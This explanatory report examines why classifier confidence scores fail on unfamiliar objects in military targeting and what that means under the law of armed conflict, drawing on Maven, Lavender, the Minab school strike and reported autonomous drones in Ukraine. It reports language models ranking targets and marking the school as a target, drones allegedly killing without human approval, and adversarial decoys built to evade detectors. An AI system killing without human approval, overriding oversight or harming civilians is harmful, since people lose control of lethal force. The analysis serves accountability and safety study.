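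Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs similar to the training data (near cases) often do poorly on very different inputs (far cases), and vice versa. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that simple methods based on the classifier's outputs are competitive on near cases but perform poorly on far ones, while the Mahalanobis distance struggles with near cases. The paper's proposed combination of several scores outperformed other methods on both, but researchers usually report that their own method performs best.

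*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) is more useful here because it tested existing methods on a practical problem. It found the same specialisation, with energy scores and some related methods performing better on near cases and a distance-based method called Residual performing better on far ones. Surprisingly, most methods did better on near cases than on far ones, such as bubbles and other particles in the water, so near cases may not always be harder outside the standard photograph collections.

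In a new field, a detection method can rank familiar inputs as less familiar than unfamiliar ones. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on natural photographs and on images of body tissue, using five networks to compute the features. On photographs, every method correctly scored familiar images as more familiar than unfamiliar ones. On tissue, several methods based on confidence scored familiar images as less familiar than real outliers, while methods based on how densely the training images fill feature space still worked. The best method was different in each field, and *SABRE* concludes that no fixed choice is safe. A military detector with this fault would flag real tanks as unfamiliar and accept harvesters, and its makers would find out only if they had tested it on unfamiliar military images.

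A detector can also become unreliable when the network changes. Many leading methods alter the values computed in the network's later layers before calculating a score. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that these methods perform inconsistently across datasets and models. They found that methods that rescale these values can fail when the layer before the output lets negative values through instead of setting them to zero. A buyer who upgrades the classifier but keeps the old detector should therefore test the two together again.

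Programs that draw boxes around objects in a wide scene may also fail to notice an unfamiliar object at all. An overlooked object gets no familiarity score, so no threshold can flag it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) provides tests that count both the unknown objects a program overlooks and those it mistakes for known ones.

### Radar images of military vehicles

There is much less military evidence. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a new collection of radar images, reports that more than half of studies on recognising radar targets still use MSTAR, the ten-vehicle set from the 1990s. The paper also describes reliable recognition of any target in an open world as unresolved. *Benchmarking Suite for Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery Anomaly Detection (SARIAD) Algorithms* (2025) describes a software package for comparing methods that find anomalies in radar images. Sandia National Laboratories,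 a US nuclear weapons laboratory, funded the package. It supports MSTAR, and its developers plan to add other collections.

Lee and Kim describe a weakness in earlier radar detectors. Engineers typically set the rejection threshold by testing it on a few unknown vehicles. As more kinds of unknown vehicle appear, the threshold becomes less accurate and eventually stops filtering them out effectively. Nobody knows in advance how many kinds will appear on a battlefield, so engineers cannot keep adjusting the threshold to match.

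Lee and Kim proposed comparing the features of each new image with those of training images from each known class in turn, and measuring how the differences are distributed. They set the thresholds using only the training images. The table gives results for the simplest version, using a quarter of the available training images.

| Known types | Unknown types | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles flagged | AUROC |
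|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | The other five | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | The other five | 69% | 52% | 62% |
| 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, T-62, T-72 | The other five | 83% | 69% | 84% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | Those three | 82% | 83% | 87% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | The other seven | 95% | 71% | 93% |

The AUROC was highest with seven unknown types. Which types were unknown mattered more here than how many there were. In the second row, where the known types were the bulldozer, the tanks, the truck and the anti-aircraft gun, the detector flagged barely half of the unknown vehicles.

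The amount of training data also had a large effect. With the first row's vehicles and 1,784 training images, the detector flagged 87 percent of unknown vehicles and accepted 88 percent of known ones. With 90 images, it flagged only 8 percent of unknown vehicles but accepted 95 percent of known ones. An engineer who checked only the known vehicles would have thought the second detector was better.

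### Scoring every layer

A network passes an image through many layers, and most detectors use only the last one or two. MACS, the method that Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, uses many layers at once. It compresses the numbers passing through each layer and sorts them into clusters. It then uses the training images to estimate which classes each cluster tends to go with, so every layer yields rough class probabilities. MACS combines these probabilities into a map and scores how closely it matches the typical map for the class the network chose. If "tank" images normally look tank-like from the tenth layer on, and a new image does so only at the end, its score is low.

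The tests used two networks trained on CIFAR-100, an older convolutional network and a transformer. Each method had one threshold, set to accept 95 percent of the familiar images that were classified correctly. The table shows the share of other images that each method accepted at that same threshold.

| Images | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, MACS | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, MACS |
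|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 57% | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| Places | 50% | 44% | 49% | 40% |
| Familiar images the network got wrong | 65% | 63% | 57% | 55% |
| Adversarial images (PGD method) | 85% | 73% | 71% | 53% |

MACS was usually somewhat better than the plain softmax score, but between 34 and 46 percent of the unfamiliar images still passed as familiar, even though they were far from the training data and should have been easier to detect. The gain was largest on attacks that push the network into confident errors, probably because the earlier layers still carry signs of the original object. MACS added about as much time as running the transformer itself, and nearly three times as much as running the convolutional network.

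Capelli and colleagues also tested an older multi-layer method that engineers have to fit on examples of unfamiliar images. On the transformer, it separated places from familiar images with an AUROC of 99 percent after they had fitted it on pictures of places. When they fitted it on house numbers instead, the AUROC fell to 3 percent, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. (The convolutional network kept its 99 percent in the same test.)

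An opponent may also target the detector itself. Capelli and colleagues note that attackers can devise inputs that evade detectors based on comparing filtered copies of an image.

### Why no detector works against every unknown

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any method could avoid these failures. In their framework, an algorithm learns only from familiar examples and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection is "learnable" if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the best achievable result, whatever the unfamiliar examples are. They proved that no algorithm can do this without restrictions on what the unfamiliar inputs can be.

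If a plywood howitzer and a real one can produce exactly the same image, any detector that accepts the real one also accepts the copy. Fang, Li and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar objects never produce identical images. A useful detector has to accept new pictures of tanks, so it must accept some images that were not in its training set, and an unfamiliar object might produce exactly those images. Training on more pictures of tanks narrows the gap between the training images and the others the detector accepts, but some other unfamiliar object could produce images that are closer still.

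One proof shows that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small picture of 10,000 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^24,082 possible versions, so the result is of little practical help.

An example by Li and colleagues shows that a correct assumption about unfamiliar inputs can improve a detector, while a wrong one can make it far worse. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for familiar vehicles and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A detector that treats values near 0 as most familiar describes the familiar vehicles perfectly and correctly ranks about 86 percent of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar vehicle. A detector that treats lower values as more familiar describes the familiar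 vehicles badly but ranks about 92 percent of pairs correctly, because it assumes that unfamiliar vehicles have higher values. If the unfamiliar vehicles average −2 instead, the first detector still ranks about 86 percent correctly, but the second ranks only about 8 percent correctly.

Fang, Li and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They recommend designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because, roughly, it requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every case. If the amount can vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive.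 However, an army that does not know which case it faces would not know whether it had collected enough data.

### What a warning is worth

An army can foresee many of the objects its classifier will have to process. Before a deployment, it can find out which farm machines, buses and ambulances people use in the area, collect pictures of them, and train the classifier to reject them or put them in classes of their own. The tests above suggest that this reduces confident errors on those objects and on very similar ones.

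In all other cases, a warning gives operators a reason to hold fire and look again. Hein and colleagues suggested that a system should respond to an unfamiliar input by having other sensors or a person check the result. Ideally, the second source fails in different ways from the first. For example, radar can still measure a boat's motion when the boat's paint has caused an error in the camera-based identification.

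How much a warning changes the odds that a label is wrong depends on the detector. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 images labelled "tank" show harvesters and the detector accepts 95 percent of the real tanks. The table uses ACET's false positive rates on CIFAR-100 and on house numbers.

| Share of harvesters that pass | Harvesters among flagged images | Harvesters among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
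| 71% | 39% | 7.7% |
| 12% | 66% | 1.4% |

When even the weaker detector flags an image, that image is about four times as likely as before to show a harvester, which is a good reason to delay an attack. But when that detector raises no warning, the chance of a harvester falls only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

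## Classifier scores in recent wars: what is on record

A low confidence score, or a warning that an input is unfamiliar, can stop an attack only if someone sees it before approving the target. Current targeting software has several steps between the classifier and that person, and the score can change form or be lost along the way. Journalists have described many of these steps in recent wars, but the cases below include no logged classifier scores, so they are better evidence of how people treat a machine's output than of how often the output was wrong.

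### From a detection to an approved target

In the invented case, the detector first outputs a box around the harvester labelled "tank, 0.98". Detection software typically drops boxes that score below its threshold and links the rest from frame to frame, so that each vehicle has one entry. The operator's screen may show the score as a percentage or a colour, or omit it. If every box scoring above 0.95 is green, the operator cannot tell a score of 0.951 from one of 0.999.

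The entry then joins information from other sources. The US military's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Shabibi (2026) distinguishes two parts of the Maven programme in *Maven's dawn*, an article for the monitoring group Airwars: algorithms that detect objects in images and video, and a display that combines all the feeds. People use the name "Maven" for both, which causes confusion. The display can list a target that came from an old database and that no image classifier ever processed.

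Software can also rank targets. Military Times reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, ranks them by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for language models, which scan and summarise documents while Maven suggests targets and helps staff set priorities. It is unclear whether a classifier's confidence affects the ranking.

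If it does, ranking can concentrate the errors at the top of the list. Suppose a classifier labels 200 objects "tank". Sixty are tanks in the open and 40 are harvesters, all scoring about 0.98. The other 100 are camouflaged tanks scoring about 0.7. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong, but if staff have time to consider only the 100 highest-scoring objects, 40% of those are harvesters.

People then review the list. In the US, this has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, a sequence the military calls the kill chain. Someone near the end of the chain may see a target's name, category and coordinates but not the picture or the score that put it on the list.

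### Reviewers with a high score and little time

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Experiments with flight simulators and medical decisions have found both, and a heavy workload tends to make people check the machine less. Those experiments do not provide an error rate for officers approving targets.

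Some deference is reasonable, because an operator who has checked 200 answers scored at 0.98 and found four wrong has learned that checking seldom changes anything. But those answers came from familiar conditions, and the operator will probably keep deferring in the harvest season, when many of the answers are wrong.

Suppose 100 vehicles labelled "tank" include 10 harvesters. A reviewer who looks closely at every picture and recognises nine harvesters in ten lets one through. If the same reviewer looks closely at only a fifth of the pictures and approves the rest, about eight get through. Either way, the records would show that a person had approved every target.

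Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports a similar warning from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that commanders and operators may become too willing to defer to the software when they are supposed to verify targets independently. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. These are expert judgements, and neither measures how often reviewers defer.

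### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system that scored people instead of pictures. According to Human Rights Watch, as cited in Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza*, the system used machine learning to score Gaza residents by the suspected likelihood that they belonged to an armed group.

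An officer who used Lavender told the Guardian he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he contributed nothing as a human beyond "a stamp of approval". If "dozens" meant 36, his reviews took about 12 minutes a day in total.

The Israeli military denies that the score decided who could be attacked. In a 2024 statement, it said that a person's inclusion in the database was not enough on its own to identify him as a lawful target, and that its artificial intelligence tools were not "the sole basis for determining targets eligible to attack". It also said that officers used Lavender alongside manual procedures and that the tool could not replace an intelligence analyst.

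The officer and the military could both be telling the truth. A 20-second check is a second step, so the score is formally not the only basis for an attack, even if the check almost never changes the result. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know how many names the reviewers rejected and what information they used. One officer's account also cannot show how most reviewers worked.

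A score for membership of an armed group has the same base-rate problem as a score for tanks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30,000 of 1 million adults are fighters. A system that flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else produces 27,000 correct flags and 9,700 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the people it flags are not fighters. A twenty-second review is unlikely to catch these errors, especially if the reviewer mainly sees the same data that produced the score.

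Lavender was not an image classifier, so its errors may not resemble those of a network classifying a picture of a harvester. Human Rights Watch criticized the inputs to Israel's systems, which it said relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most public information about the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

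The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Builders seem to have finished the walls and entrances separating it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The analyst entered the remarks in a tool not linked to the official targeting database, and they never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input.

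Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that was seven years out of date. That would date it to about 2019, after the walls went up, so the age of the imagery alone probably doesn't explain the mistake. Someone also needed to use it to check whether the site was still military.

Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through the later reviews, according to a summary in The New Indian Express.

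The people involved were overconfident, but no public account mentioned here attributes the error to a classifier's score, so Minab is not a documented case of an overconfident image classifier. Vals AI did find, though, that some commercial models also mark the school as a target. Minab does show how people can remain certain of something false after several reviews. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated entries, and each of three reviewers independently notices 80 percent of such errors. The chance that at least one of the 10 errors gets past all three reviewers is about 8 percent. If the reviewers check these targets only against the outdated entries, all 10 errors get past them.

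Accounts differ on how much reliance on artificial intelligence contributed. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that they blamed people for failing to notice the changes or add them to the database. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, also thought artificial intelligence was not the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge.

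In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel at US Central Command had relied too much on Maven. The officials could not explain why these staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

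The two accounts are largely compatible. People created the outdated entry and failed to correct it, and staff who expected the software to catch such entries had less reason to look for them. The September sources deserve more weight on reliance on the software because they took part in the investigation, but outsiders cannot check their claims until the Pentagon publishes its report.

The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. Commanders can order an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether they did so, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had breached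 its duty to take all feasible steps to check the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and searches for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. This kind of check is much more relevant to Minab than an out-of-distribution detector, because the building could have been an entirely ordinary input for an image classifier even though the database entry was wrong.

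### A vehicle in Barisha

Of the cases here, the closest to an attack that began with an image detection took place in Syria in October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the programme's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

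A farm labourer named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he had been on his way home from an olive press with two friends when helicopters attacked. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software may have correctly detected a vehicle. A score of 0.98 for "vehicle" would not have shown whether the people in it were fighters or farm workers. Shabibi's account does not show what label or score the software gave, or what else the commander knew.

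### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and the Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. It compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row follows from the first two.

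| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but this difference could be due to chance.

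Changes in US policy could also explain the rise in strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International counted 14 US air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The number therefore more than doubled in 2017, before Maven could have had much effect.

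These looser rules also make the comparison less reliable, because they applied during roughly the last nine months of the "before" period. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same area. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used artificial intelligence, so outsiders cannot make that comparison. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that significant conclusions about the role of artificial intelligence are "nigh impossible".

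Shabibi's central claim in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it did. The figures support that claim, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. One would expect more strikes from a system meant to find targets faster, but also from a government that had just relaxed its rules.

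Somalia would also be a poor place to look for errors caused by unfamiliar terrain, because developers first trained Maven's algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Manson's accuracy figures for the first models, below 30 percent and at times below 10, are for new terrain, and the Intercept does not apply them to Somalia.

The article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The spokesperson's quoted remarks do not address the Somali figures.

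### Drones said to have killed without human approval

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026) discusses a report, which surfaced on 10 June, about a test in Ukraine in mid-2024. Ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar allegedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers without a person approving the individual attacks.

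The claim comes from a single source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and remains unproven. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. A drone developer may well know about such a test, but would also benefit commercially from a reputation for advanced drones.

If the test happened as described, the software's rules for accepting a target, which might include a score threshold, were the last check before each attack. The article gives no threshold, list of classes or test results. According to the article, drones without a data link may also leave few operator logs or video recordings. A drone that destroys itself on impact could destroy the only copy of its scores if it has not transmitted them.

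### What investigators would need

Investigators have not traced a confirmed strike in any of these cases to a high classifier score on an unfamiliar object. Such strikes may be rare, or people outside the military may be unable to recognise them. The public record is not enough to tell which, because the necessary evidence, if it exists, would be in military files.

To reconstruct a suspected case, an investigator would need the original image, the version of the network, the raw scores for every class and the threshold in use. With these, a laboratory could run the network again and check whether it repeats the error. The investigator would also need a record of what the reviewer's screen showed and how long the reviewer looked at it, because a reviewer can't act on a correct warning that the display leaves out.

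Raw scores for 20 classes take up about 80 bytes, so storing them for 10,000 detections would take less than a megabyte. Images take much more space, but a force could keep only those that led to an attack. A drone with a weak link could send its raw scores and one small picture just before impact.

Investigators would also need test results from before the strike, especially for objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. If a force had tested its classifier on local farm machinery and found that a third of the harvesters scored above 0.95, a high score in a field would be weaker evidence of a tank than the same score at a tank depot. None of the accounts above includes such a test for a system used in these wars.

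The number of strikes makes the lack of records more serious. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Many of those targets may have come from databases, without an image classifier. But if even a tenth depended on a classifier, and one in 100 of those was a confident error, 13 or 14 strikes would need investigating. The commentary criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

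Public registers of incidents add little, because they depend on the same press reports. Bureau of AI's entry for Barisha, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, relies on a single article. Official disclosure is slow even in the most prominent case, the school strike in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a provision in a House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way, although officials said that it had been nearly complete for months.

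## Why a high score does not show the absence of doubt

Under a score-threshold rule set at 0.95, a harvester that the classifier labels "tank, 0.98" would be treated as a tank, and nobody would have to check further. Classifiers sometimes give harvesters such scores, but these errors alone do not make the rule unlawful, because the law allows for honest mistakes by attackers. The main argument against the rule has four steps.

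1. A confidence score estimates what an object is on the assumption that its image resembles the training images.
2. Doubt about whether the object is civilian includes doubt about whether that assumption is true.
3. The score carries no reliable sign that the assumption has failed.
4. A high score alone therefore cannot show that there is no doubt.

A formula makes the first step more precise. Let s be the chance that a familiar object with a certain high score is military. Let u be the chance that an object with that score is unfamiliar, and q the chance that such an unfamiliar object is military. The chance that the object is military is then

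(1 − u) × s + u × q

Good calibration makes the score a good estimate of the chance that a familiar object is a military target. But even if every familiar object with a given high score were a target, the chance for any object with that score would be only 90 percent if one in ten were unfamiliar and civilian. The network cannot learn from its training images what share of these objects will be unfamiliar, or what share of the unfamiliar ones will be targets, because both depend on what is in the field that day.

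Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who taught law at the US Naval War College, defend autonomous weapons, but in *Out of the Loop* they hold that doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances hesitate. An operator who trusts the 0.98 may feel no doubt, but this test depends on how a reasonable attacker would respond, so the operator's confidence does not refute the second step. A reasonable attacker who knows that the classifier has to call everything a tank, a truck or a howitzer would hesitate if the object might be something else. In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull also treats uncertainty about whether a weapon has identified its target correctly as a possible problem under the treaty's doubt rules.

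*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) shows that lawyers and states disagree about how much doubt bars an attack. Whatever the standard, it has to apply to all of the attacker's doubt, including the part the score leaves out.

The third step rests on evidence that networks often give high scores to unfamiliar objects that share features with the training classes, and that an enemy can deliberately make decoys and patterns that score high. A high score therefore does not show that the object is familiar. A low score is still a good reason to be careful, because scores do sometimes fall when they should, as they did for the whaling ship.

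The word "alone" in the fourth step matters because "tank, 0.98" is much stronger evidence if a commander has good reason to believe that there are no farm machines in the area. That reason must come from something other than the score, such as a recent survey.

### A test that predicts 2.2 percent

Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects and its software passes those it labels as military with a score above the threshold. All the figures are invented.

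| Objects | Number | Passed as military |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar military | 300 | 270 |
| Familiar civilian | 600 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar civilian | 100 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 306 |

Of the 306 objects that pass, 36 are civilian, or 11.8 percent. Engineers who tested the software only on familiar kinds of object would have predicted 6 in 276, or 2.2 percent. Their test was accurate for those objects, but it could not show how the software would handle the 100 unfamiliar ones.

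A pass rate of 30 percent for unfamiliar objects is not especially pessimistic, since the average in the ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues was more than twice as high. If 60 of the 100 unfamiliar objects passed, 66 of the 336 objects that passed in total would be civilian, or 19.6 percent. The example assumes that every unfamiliar object is civilian. If half of the original 30 that passed were new enemy vehicles, the civilian share would fall to 6.9 percent.

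An out-of-distribution detector helps. If it stops 24 of the 30 unfamiliar objects that would have passed, and wrongly rejects no familiar ones, 12 of the remaining 282 objects are civilian, or 4.3 percent. This is a large improvement, but the civilian share is still about twice what the engineers predicted.

Stopping 24 of 30 is also a good result for objects that resemble the training classes. The better of the two training methods by Hein and colleagues flagged only about 29 percent of the CIFAR-100 images. At about that rate, a detector would stop 9 of the 30 and leave 27 civilian objects among 297, or 9.1 percent.

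### Why a higher threshold need not help

Raising the score threshold can reject many real tanks while still accepting most unfamiliar objects as tanks. Suppose engineers raise the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99. The system now rejects the many real tanks that scored between those values, but few of the unfamiliar objects, because most of them scored above 0.99.

| | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
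|---|---|---|
| Familiar military objects passed | 270 | 210 |
| Familiar civilian objects passed | 6 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar civilian objects passed | 30 | 28 |
| Civilian share predicted by the test | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Actual civilian share | 11.8% | 12.5% |

The civilian share has risen slightly, even though the change appears from the test to have more than halved the problem. A higher threshold lowers that share only if it removes a larger fraction of the civilian objects than of the military ones. Here it removes 17 percent of the civilian objects and 22 percent of the military ones. If it had cut the unfamiliar objects from 30 to 10, the share would have fallen to 5.4 percent. Engineers can find out whether a higher threshold will raise or lower the share only by testing unfamiliar objects.

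With the higher threshold, 30 civilian objects pass instead of 36, which is a reasonable argument for the rule. But any change that led to fewer attacks would probably also reduce this number. The higher threshold does not make a particular score above it more trustworthy.

A fixed threshold also gives an opponent a target score when computing an adversarial pattern. Keeping the threshold secret or changing it often makes this a little harder, but a pattern that scores 0.999 will pass almost any threshold that real tanks can also pass.

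The opponent can also make the threshold less reliable without changing any civilian objects. Suppose it camouflages its vehicles so well that only 135 of them pass at the original threshold instead of 270. The same 36 civilian objects now make up 21 percent of everything that passes, so a high score is much weaker evidence that an object is one of the opponent's vehicles, even though the network and the threshold are unchanged.

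### What the duty to verify adds

Even if a high score removed all doubt, attackers would still have to do everything feasible to verify the target. A rule that stops verification at a score of 0.95 therefore conflicts with this duty whenever another useful check is available.

Schmitt and Thurnher interpret the duty to verify a target quite strictly. They say a force must make full use of any sensors, on the weapon or elsewhere, that can make identification more reliable. It could not use an autonomous weapon on its own if another source would measurably improve identification and was feasible to use. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that narrows down the enemy's location before the launch. By their reasoning, if a second drone could look at the harvester from the side, the force would have to send it, whatever the score.

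"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a force need not send a second aircraft if the risk to the aircraft outweighs the benefit, or if the aircraft would save more civilians elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to software. A command post could easily run a detector that doubles the computing time, but a small drone might not be able to.

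Commanders usually depend on information that other people have collected, but they must still judge how reliable it is. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the doctoral researcher Natali Gbele argues that when an AI system helps to choose targets, the duty to verify covers the system's accuracy and reliability as well as the target. The article cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's report on NATO's bombing campaign, which said that commanders must have an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and make sure that their forces use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

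To judge a classifier's high score, a user would need to know what the classifier was trained on, how it scores local objects outside its classes, and whether anyone has tested it in the current weather. A vendor's accuracy figure for familiar objects does not include this information.

Time pressure can make a check infeasible, and software that produces targets quickly creates time pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse for skipping checks. This seems right when the force could have processed the list of targets more slowly with little disadvantage. The argument is less clearly right when speed has real military value, for example against missile launchers that are about to fire.

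Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that an advanced military must meet a higher standard if it is able to take extra precautions. A force whose drones already carry radar and an infrared camera would therefore find it hard to justify attacking on the camera's score alone.

### What a commander knew or should have known

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic rule after a German general tried following the Second World War. An attack is not automatically unlawful because the target later turns out to have been a harvester. But reasonably available information includes what the commander should have found out. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that an attack's legality depends partly on whether the commander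 knew, or should have known, that the target might have been misidentified.

Researchers have warned since at least 2016 that softmax scores can be misleading on unfamiliar images. Officials who approve a classifier for targeting should know about the problem in general, even if nobody has tested their own system for it. A lieutenant who sees only "tank, 0.98" on a screen may have no reason to doubt the score. Human Rights Watch warns that unreliability may be invisible to the person using the system, who then cannot test what it shows.

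A score-threshold rule could make this worse by officially treating the score as reliable despite a known technical weakness. The lieutenant could say that the rules treated the score as conclusive, and the officials could say that the lieutenant approved the attack. Woodcock and Dorsey write that complex targeting systems make it harder to trace what information people had or ignored. They add that legal responsibility still exists but becomes harder to assign.

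A force's knowledge of its software also changes during a war. It might reasonably not expect to hit a harvester the first time, but after the second or third it should know that the software's scores are unreliable over farmland. That requires someone to check what the weapons hit and report the result to the units still using the software.

### Could a machine compute doubt?

Schmitt and Thurnher offer the most developed defence of letting a machine deal with doubt. Software would assign values to sensor data and combine them to estimate the likelihood that a target is lawful. The estimate would fall if the target was small enough to be a child and rise if it was a person firing a weapon. The weapon would hold its fire once doubt reached a set level. Commanders could adjust that level before launch to suit the area, and perhaps remotely during the mission, for instance after a report of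 displaced civilians.

They point out that such a weapon does not need to protect itself, so it could wait until someone fired at it, which a frightened soldier might be unable to do. They also answer the objection that only people can make subjective judgements about doubt, arguing that people would still make them, but earlier, when they set the values and when the commander decides to send the weapon into a particular area.

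*Out of the Loop* makes a serious argument, and the treaty does not prohibit using numbers to help judge doubt. But the likelihood it describes is meant to take in all the information available to the weapon, whereas a softmax score only divides certainty among the listed classes. To serve as that measure of doubt, the score would have to account for the chance that the object belongs to none of those classes. The paper, published in 2013 when by its account fully autonomous weapons were still being designed, does not explain how to calculate that chance. It acknowledges that developing algorithms that measure doubt precisely would be very challenging.

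Their threshold also works in the opposite direction from a score-threshold rule, because the programmed limits, which they call "shut-down criteria", make the weapon stop or ask a person for guidance. Reaching the required score prevents a shutdown, but the commander still has to consider how much doubt the area creates and whether the settings allow for it. Such a minimum score is a sensible precaution, and it becomes a score-threshold rule only if passing it also counts as proof that there is no doubt.

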